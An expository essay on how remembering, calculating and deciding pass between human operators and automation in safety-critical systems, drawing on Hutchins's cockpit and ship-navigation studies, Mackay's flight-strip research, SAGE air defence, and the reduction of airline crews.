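# How cognitive work moves from people to software in safety-critical systems

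## What does it mean for people and software to think as one system?

A safety-critical system is one whose failure can kill or injure people or cause severe damage. Examples include airliners, ships, nuclear power stations, chemical plants and intensive care units. Operators are the people who run or supervise these systems while they are in use, such as pilots, air traffic controllers, ship's officers and clinicians. Much of their work is cognitive. They perceive what the system is doing, remember what it did earlier, calculate what it will do next and decide how to respond.

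Operators have always relied on charts, dials, checklists and colleagues for some of this work. Over several decades they have also acquired automation, meaning a machine or program that does a function a person did or could do. In *Cognitive Technologies*, Woods (1985), who worked at the research centre of the engineering company Westinghouse, described how people moved from the hand-and-eye skills of steering a process to monitoring it, planning and dealing with faults as machines took over control. He also saw that programs had begun to diagnose and recommend, so operators increasingly dealt with a second, artificial decision-maker.

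People and software "think as one system" when they share the work of sensing a process, holding the relevant facts, comparing those facts with a goal, and choosing an action. The outcome depends on how these functions fit together, whichever of them a person performs. This does not require the software to understand anything or the combination to have a mind of its own. Saying that software "remembers" means only that it stores a value, and saying that it "decides" means only that it selects an action.

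The parts of the system pass information along as a series of representations. A representation is anything that carries information in a usable form, such as a dial, a chart, a spoken number, a memory or a data record. In *A socio-technical analysis of functional properties in a joint cognitive system*, Adriaensen, Patriarca and colleagues (2019) examined an aircraft cockpit in these terms. They point out that people, displays and other tools all transform information as they pass it on, for instance from something heard to something seen, and that human cognition accounts for only part of this transformation.

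### A tank, a valve and a limit

One example is a chemical tank with a floor area of five square metres. Liquid flows in at a rate that depends on other parts of the plant and flows out through a valve. The level must stay below four metres. The level rises at a speed equal to inflow minus outflow, divided by the floor area.

In the oldest arrangement, an operator reads a gauge on a tank and turns the valve by hand. At ten o'clock the level is 3.2 metres, which she writes on a log sheet. At ten past it is 3.4. The level is rising two centimetres a minute and is sixty centimetres below the four-metre limit, so she has half an hour. The tank's cross-section is five square metres, so she can also work out that inflow exceeds outflow by a hundred litres a minute. She opens the valve enough to increase the outflow by somewhat more than that. Even here she has help, because the gauge measures the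 level, the log sheet preserves the earlier reading, and a red line marks the limit so she doesn't have to remember it.

Now the plant fits a level transmitter, a motorised valve and a controller. The operator enters a target, say 3.0 metres. Every second or so the controller subtracts the target from the measured level and sets the valve accordingly:

valve opening = usual opening + K × (measured level − target)

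With K at 50 percentage points per metre, a level 20 centimetres too high opens the valve by a further 10 points. Many controllers also add in a running total of past errors, because without it a lasting increase in the inflow would leave the level above the target. The operator no longer does the half-hour sum, but she has to choose the target. That takes judgement, because a high level keeps a reserve for the units downstream while a low one leaves room for a surge. She also has to check that the transmitter reads true, notice when the valve is fully open and the controller can do no more, and take manual control of the valve if necessary. This is supervisory control, in which a person sets goals for an automatic system, watches it and steps in when needed, instead of controlling the process directly.

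In the last arrangement, software also picks the target. It uses the delivery schedule and downstream demand, and might lower the target to 2.2 metres before a large delivery. The operator watches a screen and can override the software. She now has to tell whether 2.2 metres is a sensible preparation or the result of a wrong entry in the schedule, so she needs to understand the program as well as the tank. Some of the thinking has also moved to people outside the room, such as the engineers who wrote the rules for choosing targets and whoever types in the schedule.

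| | Person with gauge and valve | Controller holds the level | Software also sets the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Senses | Gauge, read by the operator | Level transmitter | Transmitter, flow meters, data from other units |
| Remembers | Operator and log sheet | Controller (target, past errors); operator (reasons for the target) | Software (target, history, schedule) |
| Compares | Operator: level with limit | Controller: level with target; operator: target with conditions | Software: level with target, and target with conditions |
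| Decides | Operator | Controller: valve; operator: target | Software: valve and target; operator: whether to step in |
| Acts | Operator's hand | Controller, through the motorised valve | Software, through the motorised valve |
| New tasks for the operator | (starting point) | Choosing targets, checking equipment, taking over | Judging the software's targets, following its reasons, overriding |

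The control problem is the same in every column of the table. Hollnagel and Lind define it as a process with inputs that a decision-maker can manipulate and outputs that give information about the state of the process. Their definition applies whether the decision-maker is a human, a computer, or both together, though they add that the shared case raises philosophical problems of its own. The tank always has one such input, the valve, and one such output, the level, which is why the work can move from the person to the software one function at a time.

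Moving control of the valve from the operator to software changes how a fault appears to the operator. Suppose the measuring device sticks at 3.0 metres, the target level. An operator who has just opened the valve by hand expects the pointer to fall, so a pointer that doesn't move is a clue that something is wrong. The controller computes a difference of zero between the reading and the target, and leaves the valve where it is. If the inflow then rises, the tank fills while the screen shows the level exactly on target, and unless the plant has a separate high-level alarm, the operator may have no reason to check.

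Erik Hollnagel and David Woods, who founded the field of cognitive systems engineering, distinguish two ways a tool can work, which Bade (2008) describes in *Cognitive systems*, a review of their two books on the subject. A tool can be an amplifier, which extends what the operator can perceive and do, or an interpreter, which handles every exchange between the operator and the process. With an interpreter, the operator experiences the tool's picture of the process and may understand no more than the display shows. Hollnagel and Woods suggest that people are more likely to use a computer as an interpreter as its functions become more sophisticated, and they want designers to aim for amplification. They argue this from how such systems work, and the passages Bade quotes include no measurements to support it. Designers also can't always follow the advice. Nobody can look into a reactor core,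 for example, so its operators depend on some interpretation whatever the design.

### Storing, advising and acting

The psychology paper *Cognitive Offloading* (Risko and Gilbert, 2016) defines cognitive offloading as physical action taken to reduce what a task demands of the mind. Its examples are tilting the head to look at a rotated picture and setting a reminder on a phone. Writing about control rooms and cockpits uses the term more broadly, for any remembering, calculating, monitoring or deciding that moves from a person to a tool or program. This broader use conflates three things that have quite different consequences.

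One is storing information in a tool, such as the log sheet or the red line. The tool holds a fact until the operator wants it. She still has to look, interpret and act, and if she forgets to look, the fact goes unused.

When software calculates or advises, the operator still acts but must also judge the software's answer. The tank's display might read "30 minutes to limit", or recommend opening the valve to 60 per cent, but the valve does not move until she moves it. Woods worked through this case with an imaginary computer consultant of the kind that designers of expert systems were then building. The program prompts the user for data and offers a solution, which the user accepts or overrides. He argued that, in the system as a whole, the user only gathers data and filters out bad solutions. The user is responsible for the outcome but in practice can only accept or reject what the program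 offers. Woods expected some users to reject the machine habitually and others to stop overriding it at all, because the consequences of overriding wrongly would be too serious for them. He also admitted that researchers knew very little about how well people filter another decision-maker's solutions.

Then there is software that decides and acts, as the controller does with the valve. A simple test separates it from the other two: ask what happens if the operator does nothing. With a log sheet or a recommendation, nothing happens to the valve. With the controller, the valve moves anyway, and her silence counts as consent. (Designers can also make software wait for a person's approval before it acts, the arrangement known as human in the loop.)

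Risko and Gilbert's definition fits the log sheet well but the controller badly. They ask what prompts people to offload and how offloading affects their thinking, and they answer with a metacognitive framework, one based on people's judgements about their own mental processes. The operator on shift made no such judgement about the controller. An engineer decided what it would do, perhaps years before she was hired, through function allocation, which means deciding which tasks people do and which the machine does. Risko and Gilbert's question about consequences still applies to her, since her thinking may change whether or not she chose the tool.

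The advisory case also supplies the best reason for treating person and software as a single unit, because testing the software alone cannot establish how the two will perform together. Woods reports analyses, some of them his own work with Robert Sorkin, that model an automatic monitor and a human as two decision-makers in sequence. The monitor raises an alert, and the person weighs it against her own reading of the data and decides. In these models the pair can do considerably better or considerably worse than the monitor alone, depending mainly on how readily the monitor raises an alert, how busy the person is, and how she divides her attention. Even a monitor that is very good at distinguishing trouble from normal operation loses much of its value as evidence if its designers set it to raise alerts too readily or too rarely.

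These results come from models, but a case from military transport planning is consistent with them. *Designing human-AI systems for complex settings* (*Ergonomics*, 2023) reports that machine-generated schedules were usually out of date by the time planners saw them, because circumstances and the commander's priorities had changed. When planners could adjust the settings behind the options and add options of their own, they considered a wider range than they might have come up with unaided.

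### Names for the combination

"Human-machine cognitive network" is a convenient description of all this, but it has no agreed definition. There are many similar phrases. Woods wrote of human-machine cognitive systems in 1985, and Xu (2025), in *Human-Centered Human-AI Interaction (HC-HAII)*, writes of a "human-AI joint cognitive ecosystem". Four terms have their own research literature, and they differ mostly in what a researcher would examine after the tank had overflowed.

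The broadest term is "sociotechnical system", which covers people, technology and the organisation around them. *Cognitive Systems Engineering*, Baxter's entry in a University of St Andrews handbook, cites the Tavistock Institute's studies of longwall coal mining as an early example, though these dealt largely with physical work. A researcher in this tradition would ask about staffing, shift patterns and who reports to whom, as well as the equipment.

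The anthropologist Edwin Hutchins developed the approach called distributed cognition from his studies of navigation on a US Navy ship. Researchers who use it study how information moves between people and equipment. They would trace a level reading, for example, from transmitter to screen to log to the spoken handover between shifts, and look for the point where it was lost or its meaning changed. Many writers use the term more loosely, to say only that people always work with colleagues and tools.

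A joint cognitive system is people and machines treated as one unit that controls a process. Hollnagel and Woods define a cognitive system as one that changes its behaviour in the light of experience "so as to achieve specific anti-entropic ends". Anti-entropic means working against disorder, as someone does by keeping a tank from overflowing. Either a person or a machine can be a cognitive system, and the two working together form a joint one. Baxter adds that a person alone is never a joint cognitive system, but a person using an artefact is, and so are two people. Researchers therefore don't have to decide whether the tank's controller, which follows one fixed formula, is cognitive on its own, because they study the operator and controller together as one cognitive system.

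The word "cognitive" is misleading here because Hollnagel and Woods set internal processing aside. Hutchins gives a computational account, in which the researcher tracks how representations change, whereas Hollnagel and Woods ask what the joint system does and whether it stays in control. They would study which disturbances the operator and controller could handle together and which pushed the pair past its limits. The boundary of the system depends on the purpose of the analysis. The operator and controller may be enough to explain why the valve failed to open, but explaining why the target was so high that morning also requires including the person who typed in the delivery schedule.

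In *Literary Texts as Cognitive Assemblages*, the literary scholar N. Katherine Hayles (2019) describes a cognitive assemblage as a network in which information circulates through human and technical "cognizers" that join and leave as its configuration shifts. She defines cognition as interpreting information in contexts that connect it with meaning. This definition is broad enough to include plants at the low end, and she holds that computers meet it. The examples given for her book *Unthought* are urban traffic control, drones and trading algorithms. Interviewed in *When We Became Posthuman* (Damiani, 2025), she called it a disastrous mistake to think that only humans have agency in such assemblages. Her claims go further than Hollnagel and Woods need to go. An engineer can study whether a controller and its operator keep the level down without deciding whether the controller interprets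 anything, and Hayles offers no procedure for finding out whether they will keep it down. Her concept is better suited to systems with no fixed crew or clear boundary, such as an electrical grid, where it is hard to say who the operator is.

The tank has one operator and one controller, a setup more common in research on automation than in workplaces. *Designing human-AI systems for complex settings* criticizes the standard models for pairing a single human with a single machine on a single task. Its example is ambulance dispatch, where several dispatchers share a control room and divide a region between them while the drivers are out on the road. The two groups work in different surroundings and can take different actions. Getting an ambulance to an address takes all of them, along with the radios and screens that connect them.

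## How can a crew and its instruments remember and calculate together?

Psychologists who study memory or arithmetic ask how a person represents information and what the person does with those representations. They cannot observe either directly, so they infer both from experiments. Edwin Hutchins asked the same questions about a whole cockpit or ship's bridge, where much of the information can be observed directly. A researcher there can follow a number from a panel to a printed card, then into speech and onto a dial, and note who had access to it at each point.

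In his earlier studies of litigation in the Trobriand Islands and navigation without instruments in Micronesia, Hutchins treated reasoning as the work of individuals influenced by their culture. Watching crews navigate ships changed his mind, and he later wrote that it showed him the extent to which a cognitive achievement can belong to a group rather than to any one person.

### The landing speeds of an airliner

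Hutchins, in *How a Cockpit Remembers Its Speeds* (1995), describes how the crew of a McDonnell Douglas MD-80, a mid-sized jet, handle a small set of numbers while descending to land. An airliner's wing suits fast flight, and below a certain speed it no longer produces enough lift. To fly slowly near the airport, the crew enlarge the wing by extending slats, normally at its front edge, and flaps, normally at its rear. Each setting has its own minimum safe speed, which depends on the aircraft's weight. The crew can't extend everything early, because the air would put too much load on the slats and flaps. They have to match settings to speeds fairly precisely, then land at a speed low enough for the runway but high enough to keep control.

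One pilot flies the aircraft while the other talks to air traffic control, operates the aircraft's systems and reads the checklists. About 25 to 30 minutes before landing, when neither is very busy, the pilot not flying reads the aircraft's weight from the fuel panel. In Hutchins's example it is 121,600 pounds. This pilot then turns to the 122,000-pound card in a booklet that usually has one card for every 2,000 pounds, and puts the booklet where both pilots can see it. The card lists the speeds for that weight, so neither pilot has to calculate them.

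Each pilot has an airspeed indicator, a round dial with a needle and four sliding markers on its rim, which pilots call speed bugs. The pilot not flying reads out the speeds, the other pilot repeats them, and both set their bugs:

- 227 knots, the minimum speed for manoeuvring with slats and flaps retracted;
- 177 knots, the minimum with the slats out;
- 152 knots, the minimum with the slats out and the flaps at 15 degrees;
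- 128 knots, the landing speed with the flaps at 40 degrees.

Ten to fifteen minutes later the aircraft begins to slow. As the needle nears the bug at 227, the pilot flying calls "Flaps 0", the slats-only setting. The other pilot, who should first check that the speed is suitable, moves the flap handle to the matching label. They repeat this for the later settings. On the final approach a checklist requires both pilots to compare their own bugs with the card and with the other pilot's dial, and to confirm aloud that they agree. At 500 feet the pilot not flying reports, for example, "Five hundred feet, plus four, seven down", meaning that the aircraft is four knots too fast and descending at 700 feet a minute.

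The dial also has a fifth marker, the orange "salmon bug", which shows the target speed. On final approach, the pilot not flying must speak up whenever the speed is more than five knots off target. The pilot could subtract one speed from the other, but it is easier to look at the base of the salmon bug, which is about ten knots wide. If the needle points at any part of the base, the speed is within five knots of the target. The base was not designed as a gauge. An engineer who wrote the specifications for the Boeing 757 and 767 instrument told Hutchins that the drawings show the base just fitting between the ten-knot ticks, so that it never hides more than one of them.

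Hutchins thinks it is a mistake to call speed bugs memory aids, as people in aviation commonly do. Without bugs, a pilot has to recall the figure 152, read the current speed off the scale and compare the two numbers. With them, the pilot only has to see whether the needle is close to a marker. This judgement of position replaces the recall without improving the pilot's memory, and the cockpit as a whole now does the remembering. The pilot still needs to know what each bug stands for, because the dial has no labels for the wing settings.

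Whether to call the speed bugs a memory aid is partly a question of wording, since people call a shopping list a memory aid even though it doesn't improve anyone's memory. But the distinction matters to a designer. Someone who thinks of the bugs as reminders will assume that the pilots know the speeds and could manage without the bugs, whereas on Hutchins's account the pilots may not know the speeds at all. He did not test this. Pilots have many chances to learn the speeds as they read, say and set them, and he concedes that we can't know how long they remember them without further evidence.

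The procedure catches some mistakes better than others. Hutchins suggests that the most common error is probably swapping digits when reading the card. If one pilot sets 125 instead of 152, that bug won't match the card, the spoken figure or the other dial. Choosing the wrong card is more dangerous, because the card, the speech and both sets of bugs will all match. However, the card also shows the weight it applies to, and it normally sits a few inches below the panel showing the actual weight, so the pilots can spot the error at a glance. If the panel is wrong, they have only their sense of what speeds are usual to help them catch the error.

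Hutchins based this account on operations manuals, recordings of crews in simulators, and his own observations on more than 100 flights. He never saw a crew fail to set the speeds, though he notes that this sometimes happens. He didn't compare cockpits with and without speed bugs, so he explains how the procedure can be reliable but doesn't measure how reliable it is.

### Finding a ship's position

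The crew on a ship's bridge have to do arithmetic and geometry to navigate. Hutchins (1995), in *Cognition in the Wild*, studied the navigation teams of US Navy ships. One person can navigate in open water, but entering a harbour takes a team. The team keeps a running plot of the ship's position, which the officer directing the ship's movements relies on.

Hutchins calls the procedure for finding each new position the fix cycle. The team picks three landmarks that appear on the chart. Observers aim a telescopic sight, called an alidade, at each landmark and read its bearing, its direction in degrees clockwise from north. A recorder writes the bearings in a log. The plotter then sets each one on a hoey, a protractor with a movable arm, and draws a line on the chart through the landmark at that angle. The ship must be on all three lines, so its position is where they cross. Hutchins regards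 this sequence as one computation, in which a direction in the world becomes three digits, then speech, then writing, then an angle and finally a pencil line.

Two lines are enough to give a position, and Seifert and Hutchins explain in *Learning from Error* that the third exposes mistakes. Three lines never meet perfectly, and a wrong bearing makes the small triangle between them bigger. The two researchers watched teams on several ships and found surprisingly high rates of error, but the teams detected and corrected virtually all of their errors themselves. This finding would not include mistakes that neither the crew nor the researchers noticed. A screen that displays only a finished position has no such triangle, a difference to bear in mind when considering the grounding of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, which Lützhöft and Dekker (2002) discuss in *On Your Watch*.

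The way sailors progress through the team also helps. Beginners take bearings and more experienced sailors process them, so the plotter has usually done the observers' job and can guess how a bad figure came about. Seifert and Hutchins give an example from a different calculation. At noon, with the ship already west of the harbour, someone asked a novice how much further west it could go and still be back by four o'clock. He marked a spot four hours' sailing from the harbour. A more experienced sailor saw that the ship could not go that far and return in time. The novice should have subtracted the time needed to reach the harbour from the four hours available, then halved the remainder. If the harbour was an hour away, for example, that would leave three hours, so the ship could sail west for another hour and a half before turning round.

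Some ships add an evaluator, a qualified navigator who does none of the calculations and only watches for errors. If the evaluator helped with the work instead, the team might make fewer errors but would also catch fewer. When the workload is heavy, people under stress make more mistakes and have less attention to spare for anyone else's.

A mariner on the gCaptain forum, commenting on Hutchins's earlier paper *The Technology of Team Navigation*, recognised the procedure from Navy bridges between 1972 and 1987. The mariner pointed out that the paper leaves out a second team, which simultaneously plots the position by radar as a comparison and backup. A researcher who studies only the bridge will therefore miss some of the system's protection against error.

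### When the gyrocompass failed

The fix cycle relies on a gyrocompass, an electrically powered compass that indicates true north. Repeaters copy its reading to other parts of the ship. *USCG Cable Ship Pequot*, a description of one Coast Guard vessel, explains that an observer could read a landmark's true bearing directly from a repeater, and its relative bearing, the angle measured from the ship's bow, from a separate outer ring.

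Hutchins (1991), in *Organizing Work by Adaptation*, analyses what happened when a large ship lost its gyrocompass while entering harbour. The observers could still take relative bearings, but the team now had to turn them into true bearings by hand, using the magnetic compass, which many large vessels keep as *Compasses*, a chapter on navigation equipment, describes, as a backup. A magnetic compass has two errors. Variation is the angle between magnetic north and true north at that place. Deviation comes from magnetism in the ship itself and changes with the ship's heading. Navigators call removing these errors "correcting" the compass, in the vocabulary of *Compass Conversions*. The sum for each landmark is:

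true bearing = relative bearing + compass heading + deviation + variation

Easterly errors count as positive and westerly ones as negative, and if the total reaches 360 the navigator subtracts 360. Suppose the compass heading is 52°, the deviation is 3° east and the variation is 14° east. With three invented landmarks, the work looks like this:

| Landmark | Relative bearing | Compass heading | Deviation | Variation | True bearing |
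|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lighthouse | 310° | 52° | 3° | 14° | 379° − 360° = 19° |
| Water tower | 24° | 52° | 3° | 14° | 93° |
| End of pier | 85° | 52° | 3° | 14° | 154° |

If someone forgets to correct for the 3° of deviation, the line from a landmark two nautical miles away will miss the ship's true position by nearly 200 metres.

Worked out row by row, this takes nine additions for every fix. But the heading, deviation and variation describe the ship, and as long as it holds its course they are the same in every row. Someone can add them once, giving a true heading of 69°, and then add 69 to each relative bearing. That takes five additions, and it also suits a team, because one person can work out the heading while another waits for the bearings. (If the ship is turning, they need the heading at the moment of each sighting.)

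Hutchins describes the crew searching rather chaotically through different ways of doing the calculation and sharing it out before settling into a stable pattern. In retrospect, the pattern looked like something a designer might have produced. Some of the response came from conscious reflection, but Hutchins argues that the division of mental work did not. Each person adapted to what seemed to be the demands of his own task, and the team was already using the solution before any of its members had recognised it.

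For example, a plotter who keeps receiving separate corrections might ask the recorder for a single figure, only to save himself trouble. The recorder works it out and uses it again for the next landmark. The two of them now have a new procedure, though nobody proposed it. This example is invented, as are the numbers in the table.

Hutchins's claim rests on a single incident, and he has to infer what the crew had not thought of from what they said and did. Some of them may have understood the pattern without mentioning it. The incident is better evidence that a crew can take back a calculation from a machine at short notice when its members know which numbers go into it and still have the instruments to get them.

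### What paper flight strips do

Everyone on a ship's bridge would notice the loss of a gyrocompass. Losses are harder to notice when software replaces a paper document, because the program keeps all the information that was on the paper. The best-known example is the flight strip, a slip of paper on which air traffic controllers keep track of one aircraft. For *Is Paper Safer?*, Mackay followed a team of controllers at the Athis Mons centre near Paris for four months, took detailed notes on over 100 hours of work, and also compared eight control rooms in France and the Netherlands.

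One of her examples is the strip for Air France flight 540 from Bordeaux to Orly. A computer had printed the flight's planned route and authorised altitude of 31,000 feet. The controller had written in the new altitude of 25,000 feet, with an arrow to show that the aircraft was descending and an underline to record the pilot's agreement. A circle around the code for Orly showed that the aircraft would soon land there, and a "V" showed that it could skip two beacons on its route.

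Engineers told Mackay that strips mattered because of the information printed on them. Some system designers went further and argued that writing on a strip was functionally the same as choosing from a menu with a mouse. Mackay disagreed, because she had seen how much the controllers did with the strips as physical objects.

When a new strip comes out of the printer, a controller has to pick it up and place it on the board, which makes him register the new flight. Controllers hold a strip in their hand to remind themselves to deal with it next, and put the strips of two conflicting aircraft side by side. When they take over a position, most of them touch every strip and move some of them around. Mackay thinks that moving the strips helps controllers remember more than the resulting layout does. If she is right, software that sorted the strips automatically could weaken controllers' grasp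 of the traffic even if it kept the board tidier.

The board also lets controllers see what their colleagues are doing. Two people can write on different strips at the same time, and each checks the other's note at the next opportunity. When controllers divide or combine sectors of airspace, everyone can see who picks up a strip and so takes responsibility for the aircraft. Colleagues nearby follow the traffic even when they seem to be chatting, and they often step in before anyone asks. The prototypes intended to replace paper reduced the overlap between controllers' roles. That might make responsibilities clearer, but it also left fewer opportunities for one controller to catch another's mistake.

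Paper provides a backup as well. The computers that print the strips break down fairly often, and controllers then write them by hand.

*Distributed Cognition for AI-supported Remote Operations* (2025) describes a related problem for teams whose members work in different places. Colleagues coordinate partly by anticipating one another's needs without speaking, and this becomes harder when they depend on messages and calls.

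Mackay's observations do not establish that paper is safer. She reports that nobody had attributed a death to French civilian controllers, but those controllers also had radar, long training and attentive colleagues, and her study can't separate the effect of the paper strips from the effects of these. Durso, Batsakes and colleagues (2004), in *The Use of Flight Progress Strips While Working Live Traffic*, recorded strip use during real operations and found it similar across many situations, though some uses varied with altitude, staffing and how the team cooperated. A trial with one controller working alone could therefore miss some of what a team would lose without strips.

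Mackay wanted to keep the paper strips and turn them into an interface to the computer. *From Paper Flight Strips to Digital Strip Systems* (Huber, Gramlich and Grundgeiger, 2020) reports that European centres that control the lower airspace have instead adopted digital strips. Researchers had expected this to change controllers' work radically, whereas the study's subtitle refers to "changes and similarities". Controllers can evidently work without paper, but Mackay's findings are still useful to anyone designing a replacement, who should check how controllers will remind themselves of the next task, see each other's work and carry on when the computer fails.

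### Does a cockpit really remember?

Hutchins says that a cockpit remembers because the crew create a representation, save it and use it later to organise what they do. The philosophers Fred Adams and Ken Aizawa, prominent critics of the wider idea that thinking can extend beyond the brain, argue that an object can affect a cognitive process without being part of it. In their view, thoughts have meaning in their own right, whereas a marker at 128 knots means "landing speed" only because pilots treat it that way. Human memory also has regularities that external records lack, such as people's tendency to recall the first and last items on a list better than those in the middle. A science that grouped human memory with external records might discover very little that was true of both.

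Hutchins accepts that people and instruments differ. A pilot is much more likely to forget a speed than a properly set speed bug is to lose its setting, which he gives as part of the reason crews use speed bugs. He argues for studying the larger system because even a complete theory of individual memory would not explain how the cockpit gets its speeds right. The same holds for groups. In *Cognition in the Wild*, he used computer simulations of communities of neural networks to explore how communication affects what a group can do. He found that more communication is not always better, which studying a single network would not have revealed.

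These findings are compatible with the philosophical objection. Anyone who dislikes the phrase "the cockpit remembers" can say instead that two pilots set some markers and later acted on them. This leaves out nothing important, as long as the account still follows the speeds through the card, the speech and the dials. Following those representations provides the explanation, and the word "memory" adds little beyond encouraging researchers to look outside the pilots' heads. Research on joint cognitive systems is already done without the word.

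A more practical way to decide what to study is to choose the scale at which the data show stable, coherent patterns, as *Where to find the mind* (2010) recommends. In one of its examples that scale is a group, and in another it is an individual. For landing speeds, the cockpit seems a sensible choice, because the procedure stays much the same whichever two pilots carry it out. Designers have also used the larger unit. *Channels and Substrates* (2026) takes it as the basis for a model of how people analyse data with many devices. Hutchins applied it to the panel that pilots use to control the autopilot. His replacement panel, which he describes in *Distributed Cognition in Aviation*, followed the principle that important differences in meaning should be easy to see.

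Activity theorists have a different objection. Their approach, which grew out of Soviet psychology, explains what people do by their motives and treats tools as the means they use. Bonnie Nardi, who compared activity theory with distributed cognition, objected that the latter treats people and things as equivalent parts of a system, even though a navigator, unlike a chart, has a motive for keeping the ship off the rocks.

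Hutchins's own text partly answers this. In the introduction to *Cognition in the Wild*, he writes that the navigation system contains persons "who cannot be described entirely in computational terms", and his first chapter covers military rank and identity because they affect who talks to whom. He does liken a spoken number to a marker on a dial because both carry a speed, but this doesn't make the speaker like the marker. Seifert and Hutchins noticed that bearing observers often read out digits like meter readers, without thinking about the direction they stood for. They suggested showing the full circle of directions so that the observers would notice implausible readings. This remedy relies on the observers' ability to notice such readings, which an instrument such as an alidade lacks.

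Nardi's objection still holds, because following information through a system reveals little about why people agree to take part in it. Mackay reports that in 1965 French controllers received a keyboard for entering changes to flight plans and a radar display that showed flight codes. They demanded and got a bonus for using the new equipment, and one controller said they would never have used it otherwise. She also explains that controllers would be held responsible for an accident ("computers do not go to jail, controllers do"), so they could reject systems they didn't like.

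## How did the work pass from people to software, step by step?

By 1965, when French air traffic controllers won a bonus for using their new keyboards, the US Air Force had already given computers much of a similar job. Its air-defence network, SAGE (Semi-Automatic Ground Environment), tracked aircraft across the United States and guided fighters and missiles towards intruders. Meanwhile, airline cockpits were losing the specialists who sat behind the pilots. In both cases the work moved one function at a time, though not always from a person to a program.

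### SAGE: the computer tracks, the operator identifies

In the Air Force's older method, which dated from the Second World War, people watched radar screens, read positions out over the telephone and plotted them by hand on a shared map. An aircraft flying at 480 knots covers two nautical miles in fifteen seconds, so a plot was out of date almost as soon as someone made it. *Sage*, a paper by Everett, Zraket and Bennington, who worked on the network, argued that the growing threat from the air had made manual methods obsolete.

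In SAGE, radar stations sent their readings as digital signals along telephone lines to a direction centre. A computer with almost 60,000 vacuum tubes put all the readings onto one map and calculated the position and velocity of each aircraft. The basic sum for keeping a track current between radar reports is simple:

new position = last position + velocity × time elapsed

A map position needs two numbers, one for east–west and one for north–south. The designers packed both into a single 32-bit word so that one sequence of instructions could update them together, which effectively doubled the computer's speed for such work. The program also guided weapons and refreshed the operators' displays every two and a half seconds.

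More than a hundred officers and airmen still worked in each centre. They decided whether an aircraft was friendly and which weapons to commit, and they recognised some patterns faster than the computer could. The Computer History Museum's *A SAGE Defense* shows a console where operators used a light gun to assign an identification number to an aircraft on the screen. The computer also checked the operators. Everett and colleagues mention in passing that a small second screen could show an operator why the computer had rejected his action, so by the 1950s software was already blocking some human actions.

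The centres also depended on their computer more than the navigation team with the broken gyrocompass had depended on its instrument. Everett and colleagues wrote that the sector would be without air defence if the computing system stopped. To prevent this, a second, identical computer received changes in the air picture several times a minute and could take over within seconds.

The plotters at the old centres lost their work. The civilian volunteers of the Ground Observer Corps, who had telephoned in aircraft sightings, lost theirs in 1959, when the Air Force disbanded the corps as radar coverage improved. SAGE also created work for engineers and programmers. According to its history, MITRE, the non-profit company that took over SAGE's system engineering, opened in 1958 with 485 people from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology's Lincoln Laboratory. The history also records that System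 Development Corporation left its parent, the research organisation RAND, in 1956 with a $20 million contract and further contracts to program the SAGE computers.

The objections came from generals and budget officials. *The Birth of SAGE*, McMullen's Air Defense Command history, describes an "automation debate" that ran from 1951 to 1953. General Hoyt Vandenberg, the Air Force chief of staff, told Congress that any defence able to stop a quarter of attacking bombers was already very good. He pointed out that the Germans had lost only six to eight per cent of their bombers in the Battle of Britain. He thought that spending heavily to do better would take money from the bombers that deterred an attack. A group of scientists who met in the summer of 1952 estimated that existing and planned defences could stop at most 20 per cent of attacking bombers, and hoped that a more automatic system could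 stop 60 to 70 per cent.

General Benjamin Chidlaw, who ran Air Defense Command, thought the automated system was too far off and wanted something for 1955. He favoured an American version of a British system that used electronics to give human controllers more information. In the terms Hollnagel and Woods later used, he wanted an amplifier for the controllers he had. The engineers objected that the British system suited a single radar or a close group of radars and couldn't cover a wide area. The Soviet hydrogen bomb test of August 1953 did more to settle the matter than either argument, since, according to McMullen, opposition within the Eisenhower administration then dissolved.

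SAGE became fully operational in 1963, with 23 sites in the United States and Canada. By then the main threat had shifted from bombers to missiles, so nobody knows how well its operators and computers would have performed against the bomber attack the Air Force built it to stop.

### Licklider's working time

The psychologist J. C. R. Licklider thought that systems like this reversed the proper roles of people and computers. In *Man-Computer Symbiosis* (1960), he observed that people in some large computer centres mainly did whatever the designers had failed to automate. He called such systems "semi-automatic", the word in SAGE's own name, and said their designers had aimed for full automation and fallen short. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge later based a famous argument on the difficulty of these leftover tasks. Licklider proposed instead a partnership in which people would set goals,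 form hypotheses and judge results, while computers did the routine work.

His evidence was a record of his own working hours in the spring and summer of 1957. He spent about 85 per cent of the time he had regarded as thinking on getting into a position to think. He spent hours plotting graphs, and more hours telling an assistant how to plot them. When he wanted to compare six experiments on how well people understand speech against noise, he found that no two experimenters had defined the ratio of speech to noise in the same way. He calculated for several hours to make the figures comparable, and then saw the answer in seconds.

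Licklider acknowledged that his study was weak because he was its only subject, and he hoped he wasn't typical. His example also shows that preparation and judgement are hard to separate. Someone had to choose a common definition of the ratio before the six results could go on the same graph, and a different choice might have changed what he saw. If a computer prepared the graph, it would make that choice or apply one a programmer had made earlier, and the person reading the graph might never learn of it.

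Licklider did not expect the partnership between people and computers to last. He thought machines would eventually outdo people at most thinking, and an Air Force study group had estimated that they could do much of it alone by 1980. That left perhaps five years to develop the partnership and fifteen to use it, though he added that the fifteen "may be 10 or 500". In the meantime, he wanted people to handle rare events, since the chance that at least one would occur was too high to ignore.

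### From five people in the cockpit to two

Airliners on long ocean routes in the 1940s often carried a crew of five: two pilots, a radio operator, a navigator and a flight engineer. Airlines removed the last three positions over about forty years.

| Position | Main work | Where the work went | When airlines dropped it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radio operator | Long-distance messages in Morse code | To the pilots, once voice radio reached far enough | Mostly by the 1950s |
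| Navigator | Finding the position from stars, radio signals and estimated speed | To Doppler radar and then inertial navigation computers, with pilots entering the route | 1960s and 1970s |
| Flight engineer | Watching and adjusting engines, fuel, electrical power and cabin pressure | To automatic controllers and fault displays, with pilots acting on the messages | From the 1980s |

The radio operator's work passed to the pilots rather than to software, because better radios replaced Morse code with speech. The navigator's job passed to a computer. An inertial navigation system measures the aircraft's acceleration, adds it up over time to get speed, and adds up the speed to get the distance travelled from a known starting point. It works without stars or landmarks, but somebody has to enter the correct starting point. This became the pilots' task, and they could now make a new kind of mistake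 without a navigator there to catch it.

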